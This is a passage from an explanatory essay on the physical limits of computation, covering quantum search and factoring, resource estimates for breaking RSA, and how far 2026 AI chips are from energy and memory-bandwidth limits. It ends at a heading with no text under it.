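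Adding mass to a region raises the number of bits it can hold until the region becomes a black hole, which holds about 10⁶⁹ bits for every square metre of surface. A one-litre black hole would hold about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits and weigh seven times as much as the Earth.

The terms in Bekenstein's original bound were ambiguous, and Horacio Casini later proved a precise version in quantum field theory. His version concerns how well measurements inside a region can distinguish matter from empty space. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), Hayden and Wang call the popular reading of the bound, as a limit on the information in any object, "folklore rather than established fact". They tested the bound on messages to an accelerating receiver, who can see only part of space. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed it. "Zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource for checking whether a state is the expected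 one, exceeded it unless the sender's space and energy were limited too. In the case they studied, the bound therefore holds for ordinary memory, but whether it holds more generally depends on what counts as information.

### Distance and the speed of light

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so it covers six centimetres in the 0.2-nanosecond cycle of a five-gigahertz processor. Signals in chip wires are slower, and Markov notes that one cycle is far too short for a signal to cross a chip.

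This delay also limits how much parallel computing can speed up a job. In 1988 David Fisher considered a machine with unlimited processors spread through three-dimensional space. In t steps, a signal can cross only about t processors in any direction, so at most about t³ processors can affect the answer. Each carries out at most t steps, so together they carry out at most about t⁴. A job that needs T steps on one processor must therefore take at least about the fourth root of T steps on this machine. For a job of a trillion steps, that is about 1,000 steps, ignoring constants. On a flat chip, where only about t² processors are within reach, it is about 10,000. Markov regards this as one of the few reasonably tight limits on computation.

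### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies these limits together to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. The laptop contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy, by E = mc². Dividing that energy by h/4 gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

To estimate the memory, Lloyd assumed that all the matter had turned into radiation, which has a high entropy for that energy and volume. The radiation would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvins and an entropy of 2 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin. Dividing the entropy by k ln 2 gives a memory of 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, about a hundred billion times less than Bekenstein's limit for the same mass and size.

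Each bit could then flip more than 10¹⁹ times a second, and several billion times while a signal crossed the machine. The laptop would be good at jobs that divide into independent tasks, but slow at passing results between distant parts of its memory. Shrinking it would shorten the delay until, in the extreme case, it became a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, far smaller than a proton. It would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but would hold only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, the most that Bekenstein's formula allows for that radius. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, gives the ultimate laptop a memory of 10¹⁷ bits, which is roughly the figure for the black hole, not the one-litre machine.

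Nobody expects to build either. Lloyd writes that the laptop's memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if fewer than one in ten billion operations went wrong, correcting the errors would require the machine to get rid of 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun emits.

Lloyd also estimated how fast a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute. With one bit for each of its roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei and 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, it would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. That is 10²² times as many as an exascale supercomputer performs, though the two kinds of operation aren't the same.

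### The universe as a computer

Lloyd (2001), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the same reasoning to all the matter from which light has had time to reach us. He assumed a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of ten billion years, and ignored small numerical factors. This gives a mass of about 10⁵¹ kilograms and an energy of about 10⁶⁸ joules, enough for roughly 10¹⁰² operations a second, or about 10¹²⁰ over the age of the universe. Turning all the matter into radiation would give about 10⁹⁰ bits of memory. If gravity can store information too, Bekenstein's work suggests a maximum of about 10¹²⁰ bits, but Lloyd cautions that a proper calculation needs a quantum theory of gravity. By his generous estimate, all the computers people had built by 2001 had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

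Suppose a room has 400 on–off switches and only one setting of them opens the door. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ settings, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Trying them all, at one operation each, would take more operations than Lloyd estimates the universe could have performed in its history. The table shows that the size of the machine makes little difference.

| Computer | Operations | Most switches it could search |
|---|---|---|
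| Exascale supercomputer, one year | 3 × 10²⁵ | 84 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, one year | 3 × 10⁴⁷ | 157 |
| Ultimate laptop, one year | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | 193 |
| The Sun's mass at the laptop's rate, one year | 3 × 10⁸⁸ | 294 |
| All matter in the universe, since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | 398 |

The speed limit depends on the energy a machine contains, which it can reuse, while Landauer's limit applies to the heat it gives off from erasing information. The row for the Sun is therefore consistent with the energy calculation for 256-bit keys, but a machine at the speed limit would have to compute almost entirely without erasing.

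The limit in the 400-switch example applies only to brute force. If each switch clicked when it was in the right position, 400 tries would be enough.

### Does energy really limit speed?

In 2009 Levitin and Tommaso Toffoli published a further version of the speed limit, and Levitin called it "an absolute law of nature" in Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009). The theorem, which is not in doubt, limits how many distinguishable states a system can pass through in a second. Applying it to computing assumes that each logical operation needs a new distinguishable state.

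Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, constructed a counterexample to that assumption. In his quantum computer, a built-in clock determines which operation comes next. Such a clock would usually read 1, then 2, then 3, with each reading a distinguishable state. Jordan instead starts the clock in a superposition of many readings, spread as widely as the whole program is long. Steps that do nothing, before and after the program, leave room for the spread. As the superposition moves forward, it still overlaps almost completely with its starting state after one operation, and becomes fully distinguishable from it only after moving by its own width. The computer can therefore run a program of any length while passing through only about three distinguishable states. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but all the timings shift together, so the operations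 still happen in the right order.

Energy alone therefore doesn't limit computing speed, but Jordan doesn't conclude that computers could be infinitely fast. In his design, raising the speed without limit at a fixed energy requires ever stronger forces between the parts, and nobody knows whether the design could tolerate noise. Other physical facts could also limit speed. For example, if the parts can't be closer than atoms, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, a signal takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to pass between neighbours. A kilogram of ordinary matter could then perform at most about 3 × 10⁴³ operations a second, fewer than the ultimate laptop.

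Gravity also limits how much energy a machine can hold. Hsu's *Physical limits on information processing* combines the Margolus–Levitin theorem with the condition that a device must not collapse into a black hole. For a device ten centimetres wide, his formula gives a maximum of about 10⁷⁷ operations a second, whatever its mass. Doubling the width only doubles the maximum, though the volume grows eightfold. Because Hsu uses the same theorem, Jordan's objection applies to his result too.

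Lloyd's figures are therefore better described as estimates than as proven maximums, but this makes less difference for the switches than one might expect. Even if every cube of space one Planck length wide (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres) had performed one operation in every Planck time since the Big Bang, the total would be about 10²⁴⁴ operations, enough to try every setting of about 810 switches. No accepted theory allows anything like that many operations.

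### How loose are the limits?

Markov objects that most of these limits are too loose to affect real machines. He reports that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, could continue for 150 years by Lloyd's calculation and 600 by another of the same kind. Levitin's estimate was 75 to 80 years. The industry's 2014 roadmap gave 10 to 20 years, because of manufacturing difficulties and cost. In 2009, Aaronson told Physics Today that the trend would probably last no more than 20 years.

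Markov's complaint is decisive for predicting the next generation of chips, because a ceiling 10³² times above today's fastest machines is of no use to an engineer. It matters much less for conclusions about exponential search. If the limit is a billion times too high, correcting it lowers the maximum number of switches by only 30.

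## Would a quantum computer remove the limits?

A large quantum computer would solve a few important problems much faster, including factoring, but as far as anyone knows, most hard problems would stay hard. It couldn't solve the halting problem, or any other problem an ordinary computer could never solve, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer given enough time.

### Why it can't simply try every answer

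A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a *superposition* of both. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called *amplitudes*, one for each string of n bits. Popular articles often conclude that the machine tries all 2ⁿ candidate answers at once.

A quantum computer can run a checking program on every string in superposition. But measuring the qubits gives only one string, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size. If all the amplitudes are the same size, the measurement is no better than a random guess.

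Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative, so two ways of reaching the same string can cancel. A useful quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel while those of right answers add up. The hard part is doing this without knowing in advance which answers are right.

### Grover's algorithm

In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to do this for any search where a program can recognise the answer. Suppose there are four candidates and one is right.

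1. Give each candidate an amplitude of 1/2, and so a probability of 1/4.
2. Run the checking program in superposition and flip the sign of the right candidate's amplitude, which becomes −1/2. The probabilities stay the same.
3. Replace each amplitude with twice the average minus itself. The average is now 1/4, so the three wrong candidates drop to 0 and the right one rises to 1.

A measurement is now certain to give the right answer after one check, while an ordinary search might need three. Longer lists require repeating steps 2 and 3. With a million candidates, each amplitude starts at 1/1,000, and each round at first adds about 2/1,000 to the right candidate's amplitude, which is close to 1 after about 785 rounds. In general, N candidates take about (π/4)√N rounds, compared with N/2 checks on average for an ordinary search. Zalka points out in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*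 that further rounds make the right answer less likely again.

Grover's algorithm takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds, or roughly 2⁶⁴, to find a 128-bit key. The Bitcoin network makes that many guesses in about a hundredth of a second, but only because its chips work in parallel. Grover's rounds have to run one after another, since each starts from the amplitudes the previous one produced. Quantum operations are also slow. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) allows two milliseconds for adding two 33-bit numbers on a proposed machine. If each round took only that long, the search would last about 900 million years.

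Splitting the keys equally among S quantum computers makes the search only √S times faster, because each machine has N/S candidates and needs about √(N/S) rounds. A million quantum computers therefore finish only a thousand times sooner than one, whereas a million ordinary computers would finish a million times sooner than one. Finishing the 128-bit search in a year would take nearly 10¹⁸ quantum computers. Zalka proved that no other way of dividing the work does essentially better. A hybrid scheme in *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) improves on a standard parallel method, but the gain becomes negligible for long lists.

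Doubling the key length cancels the square-root saving, since a 256-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ rounds.

### Why no quantum search is faster

Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1994, before Grover found his algorithm, that any quantum search of this kind needs a number of steps proportional to √N. According to *An information-theoretic analysis of Grover's algorithm*, Boyer and colleagues then showed that even accepting a 50% chance of error doesn't improve on the square root. Zalka proved that Grover's algorithm is exactly optimal, meaning that no other method has a better chance of success after the same number of checks. The basic argument goes as follows:

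1. Run any method for T checks on a list with no right answer. At each check, the method divides a total probability of 1 among the candidates it is asking about.
2. Now make one candidate, y, the right answer. This changes only the part of the superposition that is asking about y. Later quantum steps can't enlarge the change, so the final difference is at most the sum of the changes at each check.
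3. Square this difference and add up the results for all N choices of y. The total is at most 4T².
4. To identify y reliably, whichever candidate it is, the total must be nearly 2N. So T must be at least about √(N/2), or 0.71√N. Grover's algorithm takes 0.79√N.

Step 2 relies on the *linearity* of quantum mechanics. Each part of a superposition evolves as if the others weren't there, so finding the answer in one part has no effect on the rest.

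The theorem covers only *unstructured search*, in which a method learns about the candidates solely by testing them. A method that uses some other fact about the problem may do much better.

### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor found such a method for factoring. It relies on a repeating pattern in the powers of a number. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, show how this works for 77:

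1. Choose a number that has no factor in common with 77, such as 18. Take its powers and keep only the remainders after dividing by 77, which are 18, 16, 57 and so on. The 30th remainder is 1, and after that the sequence repeats.
2. So 18³⁰ − 1 is a multiple of 77. It equals (18¹⁵ − 1) × (18¹⁵ + 1).
3. The remainder of 18¹⁵ is 43, so the two brackets leave remainders of 42 and 44. Neither bracket is a multiple of 77, so each must contain one of its factors. The largest common factor of 42 and 77 is 7, and that of 44 and 77 is 11.

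Some choices fail. For example, 15 fails because its powers repeat every five terms and step 2 needs an even number. At least half of all choices work, so a few tries are nearly always enough.

For a 2,048-bit number, the sequence is usually far too long to list. A quantum computer calculates all the powers in superposition and then applies the *quantum Fourier transform*, which makes the amplitudes cancel except near readings that fit the length of the pattern. For 77, the machine could use 14 qubits for the exponent, giving 16,384 possible readings. One likely reading is 3,823. The fraction 3,823/16,384 is very close to 7/30, closer than to any other fraction with a denominator below 77, so an ordinary computer can recover the 30.

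Shor's algorithm factors an n-bit number in roughly n³ steps. The best known methods for ordinary computers take longer than any polynomial but less than exponential time, so calling the speedup exponential, as people often do, slightly overstates it. The speedup is exponential for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, because Shor's algorithm takes polynomial time and the best known ordinary attack takes exponential time.

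### How large a machine would break RSA?

*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof, written with AI agents, that the attack works on 2,048-bit RSA keys. The remaining obstacle is noise, because the attack takes billions of operations and Gidney assumes an error in one of every 1,000. Engineers would therefore spread each *logical qubit* over many physical qubits and keep checking these for errors.

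Gidney's design needs about 1,400 logical qubits. It keeps 1,280 of them in dense storage, at 430 physical qubits each, while those in active use take 1,352 each. With working space, the total is 897,864 physical qubits. A run takes 12 hours and the attack needs about nine runs, so it takes about five days in all. He rounds these figures up to a million qubits and a week. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) had estimated 20 million qubits on the same hardware assumptions.

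Gidney saw no way to reduce the number tenfold again without changing those assumptions. Several groups changed them in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* connects each superconducting qubit to ten others instead of four. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues use single atoms that lasers can move next to one another. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob, use *cat qubits*, circuits designed to make one of the two main kinds of error extremely rare.

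| Estimate for 2,048-bit RSA | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting, four neighbours | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting, four neighbours | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | Superconducting, ten neighbours | About 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Movable atoms | 102,000 | 97 days |
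| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The smaller machines may be harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this point about Pinnacle, whose error-correcting codes also lack efficient decoding programs. Cain and colleagues describe designs with only 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, but these would take years to run. The cat-qubit estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without flipping between 0 and 1. Alice & Bob has reported 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If a qubit went an hour between flips, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

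Better programs are also reducing the resources needed. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (November 2026) describes circuits, designed with the help of a language model, that use fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, compared with 6.5 billion in Gidney's design.

Existing machines are far smaller. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and Google's Willow has 105 (Hughes 2026, *'A new record in quantum error correction'*). Cain and colleagues report that atom-based machines have computed with up to 500 qubits, and that experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms but not yet computed with them. In October 2026 Helios stored a logical qubit with about five errors per million cycles, a record according to Quantinuum. Operations between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000 (The Vanguard USA 2026, *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity*).

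Gidney's design needs an error rate about five billion times lower than the Helios memory record. Helios's error rate fell about twelvefold each time Quantinuum enlarged the logical qubit, from 7 to 19 and then to 37 physical qubits. At that rate, nine more enlargements would be enough, but each needs more qubits than the last. Gidney supports a draft US government timetable that would phase out vulnerable encryption after 2030 and ban it after 2035. He doesn't necessarily expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he doesn't want security to depend on progress being slow.

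The difficulty of factoring was always a conjectured limit on ordinary computers. Shor showed that the limit doesn't apply to quantum computers, but there may still be no fast factoring program for a laptop. If engineers can build large quantum computers, either the extended Church–Turing thesis is false in its original form or ordinary computers can factor quickly too. The encryption methods now replacing RSA depend on problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm, though it is again only a conjecture that none exists. Pappalardo and colleagues want researchers to study attacks on these methods as hard as they have studied attacks on RSA.

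### Quantum computers and NP-hard problems

Most experts believe that quantum computers can't solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. The lower bound for unstructured search doesn't prove it, because a formula or a map has structure that an algorithm might use.

Schöning's random method, run on an ordinary computer, solves 3-SAT faster than Grover's algorithm does. With 200 variables, Grover's algorithm takes about 10³⁰ rounds, while Schöning's method takes about 10²⁵ starts of 600 flips each. Combining the two reduces the number of starts to about 3 × 10¹², but that number still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is correct, ordinary computers will beat even this combination on large enough formulas.

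Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed a quantum method that does use structure. It puts a physical system in its lowest-energy state, then slowly changes the forces on it until the lowest-energy state encodes the answer. If the change is slow enough, the system stays in its lowest-energy state. Early simulations with at most 20 variables looked promising, but Wim van Dam and colleagues later constructed 3-SAT formulas on which the standard version takes exponential time. Aaronson writes in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that the quantum method is exponentially faster than one popular ordinary method on some other formulas, but that different ordinary methods solve those formulas easily.

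### Soap films, spaceships and time loops

In his survey, Aaronson asks whether anything else in physics could solve *NP-complete* problems (NP-hard problems that are also in NP) in polynomial time. One suggestion was to use soap films. Finding the shortest network that connects a set of points, with extra junctions allowed, is NP-hard, but a soap film between two glass plates seems to find it at once when pegs between the plates mark the points. Bringsjord and Taylor argued in *P=NP* (2004) that this shows P = NP, since an ordinary computer can simulate a soap film efficiently.

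Aaronson tested soap films on three to seven pegs, using glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network. With more, it often didn't, and dipping the same pegs twice could give different networks. A film can settle into a shape that any small change would lengthen, even when a shorter network exists, just as a rock can rest in a crevice high on a mountain.

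Under relativity, a computer's owner could leave it running on Earth, travel at nearly the speed of light and return to find the answer ready. For a million years to pass on Earth during one year on the ship, the ship needs about a million times the energy contained in its own mass. An exponential gain in computing time therefore takes an exponential amount of fuel. The accelerating machine, in which each step takes half as long as the last, fails because its steps shrink to the Planck time. If the first step takes half a second, this happens in fewer than 150 steps.

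If time travel were possible, a computer could use it to quickly find a setting of the variables that satisfies a formula. David Deutsch proposed that whatever goes round a time loop must come out the same as it went in. Suppose a program in the loop leaves a satisfying setting unchanged and replaces any other setting with the next one on the list. If the formula has satisfying settings, only these can come out as they went in, so the loop produces an answer after a single check. *Quantum Computational Complexity in the Presence of Closed Timelike Curves*, by Bacon, describes another method, which uses many loops and roughly doubles a tiny probability each time. Aaronson noted in 2011 that if quantum and ordinary computers both had time loops, they would be equally powerful.

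Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed that if the equations of quantum mechanics were slightly nonlinear, an error-free quantum computer could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. But most nonlinear versions of the theory would also allow signals to travel faster than light.

### A new principle of physics?

Aaronson suggests treating the difficulty of NP-complete problems as a physical principle, like the impossibility of perpetual motion. If a theory would make these problems easy, physicists could then count that as evidence against it. For example, the principle would rule out time loops and nonlinear quantum mechanics. His concrete version is that no physical process can, in general, decide within 10⁸⁰ seconds, with a two-thirds chance of being right, whether a network of 100 million people includes ten million who all know each other.

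Before 1994, someone using the same reasoning might have treated the difficulty of factoring as a principle and wrongly ruled out quantum computers. Aaronson replies that fast factoring is only a mathematical surprise, while a fast method for NP-complete problems could find the shortest explanation of almost any data and would make people "almost like gods". He admits that this is an intuition.

A more serious objection is that the principle rests on unproved conjectures. Experiments can test the law against perpetual motion, but a mathematician could overturn Aaronson's principle by proving that P = NP. Aaronson therefore suggests splitting it into a mathematical part and a physical part. The mathematical part is the conjecture that P ≠ NP and that quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently. The physical part is the claim that no device can search an unstructured list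 exponentially faster than an ordinary computer. The physical part would still hold if someone proved that P = NP, and standard quantum mechanics implies it for quantum computers. But it applies only to brute-force search, so it doesn't rule out another algorithm like Shor's.

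## How far is today's hardware from the physical limits?

The AI chips of 2026 use millions of times as much energy per arithmetic operation as Landauer's limit requires. Improving the same kind of chip could probably cut that energy by a factor of a few hundred. But chips are idle much of the time until data arrives, so faster arithmetic often wouldn't speed up an AI system. Their owners may also run short of memory, electricity or money long before they reach a physical limit.

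### Operations per joule

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a chip's efficiency is the number of FLOP it performs per joule. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, puts current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule and the maximum under Landauer's limit at about 3 × 10¹⁹. Under that limit, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature, and Forethought divides this by ten bits per FLOP. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate results.

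The figure for current chips depends on the *precision*, the number of bits that represent each number. NVIDIA's B300 is a GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that does most AI computing. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists peak speeds of 13.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 4-bit numbers and 4.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers, at 1,200 watts. The chip therefore performs 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule at 4 bits, which matches Forethought's figure, but only 3.8 × 10¹² at 8 bits. Since Forethought calculated its maximum for 8-bit numbers, the gap at the same precision is a factor of about eight million, rather than three million. Cooling, networking and other equipment raise the power to 1.9 kilowatts per chip, which widens the gap further.

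### How much room is left in present chips?

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient chips could become if manufacturers kept the present technology, in which transistors represent bits as electric charge and waste most of that charge's energy whenever they switch. Two of the three worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, and the third worked at both Epoch and MIT. Their estimate has four steps:

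1. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs at least about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of them switch in any one operation, so the minimum is about 30 switches. Control circuits and other overheads could raise this to 3,000.
2. Each switch takes between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Even the lower figure is ten times Landauer's limit, because a transistor working right at the limit would be too unreliable.
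3. Each switch also charges a short wire. The energy this takes is proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. They allowed for lengths from 12.5 to 190 nanometres and voltages from 0.1 to 0.6.
4. In the middle of all these ranges, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Drawing random values from the ranges many times gave an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4 bits.

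They compared this with NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 16 bits. Assuming that a 16-bit multiplication takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, they found room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of about five, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. The B300, unlike the H100, can do 4-bit arithmetic, and comparing it directly with the estimate leaves room for an improvement of about 420-fold. This figure is higher because real chips gain less from low precision than the 16-fold the calculation assumed. The B300 is only six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16.

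According to Ho and colleagues, GPU efficiency had doubled about every 2.7 years over the previous 15 years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years. Even then, chips would use about 10,000 times the energy at Landauer's limit, mainly because each operation would take hundreds of transistors, and each transistor would need a safety margin against errors. The 200-fold figure is therefore an engineering limit, and it doesn't apply to reversible chips, chips that compute with light, or designs that do arithmetic inside the memory.

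### Why chips wait for memory

The estimate also leaves out the energy needed to fetch numbers from separate memory chips. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), while fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

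Reading data from memory also takes much longer than doing arithmetic on it. Suppose a language model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and each occupies one byte. The 1.6 terabytes just fit on 20 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the chips do one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 3.2 trillion operations. If each chip performs 3 × 10¹⁵ operations and reads three terabytes per second, the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds, while reading the parameters takes about 27 milliseconds.

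*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives the H100's actual maximums as 2 × 10¹⁵ operations and 3.35 terabytes a second. The arithmetic then takes 0.08 milliseconds and reading the memory takes 24, so the arithmetic circuits are still idle more than 99% of the time. One person's request can't keep them busy, because the model can't compute a token until it has the previous one.

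Serving many people at once uses the idle arithmetic capacity, because the chips read each parameter once and use it for everybody's next token. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 8 milliseconds and the reading still takes 24. With about 300 users, the two times are equal. Each user still gets about 42 tokens a second, but the 20 chips together produce 12,500 a second instead of 42. This is why running a large model for one person costs far more per token than buying the service from a company with many customers. The gain is limited because the chips must also read a separate record of each user's conversation.

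NVIDIA's next chip, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 22 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. The table repeats the calculation for 20 chips of each kind. The last column gives the number of users at which arithmetic and reading take the same amount of time.

| 20 chips | Precision | Arithmetic | Reading | Users for balance |
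|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8-bit | 0.08 ms | 24 ms | 300 |
| B300 | 8-bit | 0.036 ms | 10 ms | 280 |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 0.009 ms | 3.6 ms | 400 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 0.003 ms | 1.8 ms | 570 |

Rubin is much faster than the H100, but it needs more simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy, because arithmetic improved more than memory did. Many current models need even more users because they are divided into "experts", and each token uses only a few. A batch of 300 users might send only a handful of tokens to each expert. DeepSeek-V3, a model of this type, uses at least 320 GPUs to generate text, according to its technical report, quoted in a thread in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*.

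Another solution is to put the memory on the same chip as the arithmetic. The Groq 3, a companion to Rubin, reads its memory at about 80 terabytes a second, but Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists the memory's capacity as only about 500 megabytes. Holding the 1.6-terabyte model would take about 3,200 of these chips.

No law of physics fixes the ratio between arithmetic and memory speed, so it is an engineering limit, but geometry makes it hard to improve. Doubling a flat chip's width gives four times the area for arithmetic, but only twice the length of edge for connections to memory beside it. There is also a mathematical limit. By Hong and Kung's theorem, when large matrices are multiplied by the standard method, four times as much fast memory only halves the minimum traffic between fast and slow memory.

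### How delay limits training

A company that wants to train a larger model in the same time can use more chips, but the chips then have to exchange more data. Training is mostly matrix multiplication. In the cube that illustrated Hong and Kung's theorem, the volume represents the arithmetic and the faces represent the data. Cutting the cube into eight smaller ones, one per chip, leaves each chip with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. After enough cuts, the chips spend most of their time moving data. This happens on an H100 when 8-bit matrices have fewer than about 900 rows and columns.

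Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that, for a three-month training run on H100s, the time spent moving data would begin to waste much of the chips' capacity at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 100 times the size of the largest run at the time. Beyond that size, adding chips still helps, but by less and less.

Delay sets a firmer limit. Training goes through the data in batches, and the model has to learn from one batch before it starts the next. Within each batch, the layers also have to work in order. The argument goes as follows:

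1. Suppose the model has 100 blocks of layers. Each batch then requires 400 matrix multiplications in sequence, two per block on the way forward and two on the way back.
2. Starting a multiplication and sending the result to other chips takes at least about nine microseconds, however many chips share the work. A batch therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months allow about 2.2 billion batches. At four million tokens each, that is about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
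4. By a common rule of thumb, a model should learn from 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model would have about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Halving the delay would allow twice as many tokens and so a model twice as large, which together need four times as much computing. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to its assumptions, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that it could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

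Larger batches would raise the limit too, but once a batch is large enough to show clearly how the model should change, more examples add little. Nobody knows exactly how this size changes as models grow. Under the most favourable assumption considered, training runs would still use chips efficiently up to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

Light travels 2.7 kilometres in nine microseconds, so most of the delay comes from overheads in chips and network equipment, not from distance. Engineers can reduce these overheads, perhaps tenfold, and can also connect more chips with fast links. In the H100 systems that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled, the fastest links joined eight GPUs. Joining all the GPUs with these links would raise the point at which chips begin to waste capacity from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Rubin's fast links join 72 GPUs, so 2 × 10²⁸ is probably too low for current machines.

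### Has hardware progress nearly ended?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) argued that AI will soon stop improving much because hardware has reached its limits. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do whatever people can, and he includes physical work. Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and his research on low-precision arithmetic has influenced chip design.

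He starts from the premise that computation is physical. To combine distant pieces of information, a program first has to bring them together, which takes time and energy. For example, a processor keeps data in small stores of fast memory called caches. The larger caches are slower than the smaller ones, even though they use the same technology, because they are further from the circuits that do the computing. The premise is correct, but it doesn't show how close today's hardware is to the limits.

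The next premise is that moving data takes more resources than calculating, and that the gap widens as transistors shrink. He writes that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second but couldn't supply it with data. The energy figures and the 1.6-terabyte example support this premise. He also claims that the transformer, the design behind most language models, is close to physically optimal. Showing that would take a lower bound for every possible design, and he doesn't offer one.

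Dettmers then argues that GPUs have used up their gains. He says performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later progress came from features manufacturers could add only once, such as special circuits for matrices, stacked memory, and 16-bit, 8-bit and finally 4-bit numbers. In his view, going below 4 bits would bring only trade-offs. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

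His fourth premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources. Scaling laws, the measured relation between a model's errors and the computing used to train it, give this some support. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the avoidable part of a model's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the computing, so each halving multiplies the computing needed by 64. But halving the error may far more than double a model's value to users, so this alone doesn't show that further scaling would be a poor investment.

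Dettmers concluded from these premises that scaling had one or perhaps two years left. In the past, exponential improvements in chips kept the exponential growth in computing affordable. If chips no longer improve that way, companies have to spend more to sustain the growth. He also concluded that an AI couldn't improve itself very far, since it would face the same diminishing returns. He compares this to the human brain, which he thinks can't grow because a pregnant woman's gut couldn't absorb enough food for a larger one. The comparison is weak, because a data centre's power supply has no such fixed maximum.

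### The reply, and the evidence from 2026

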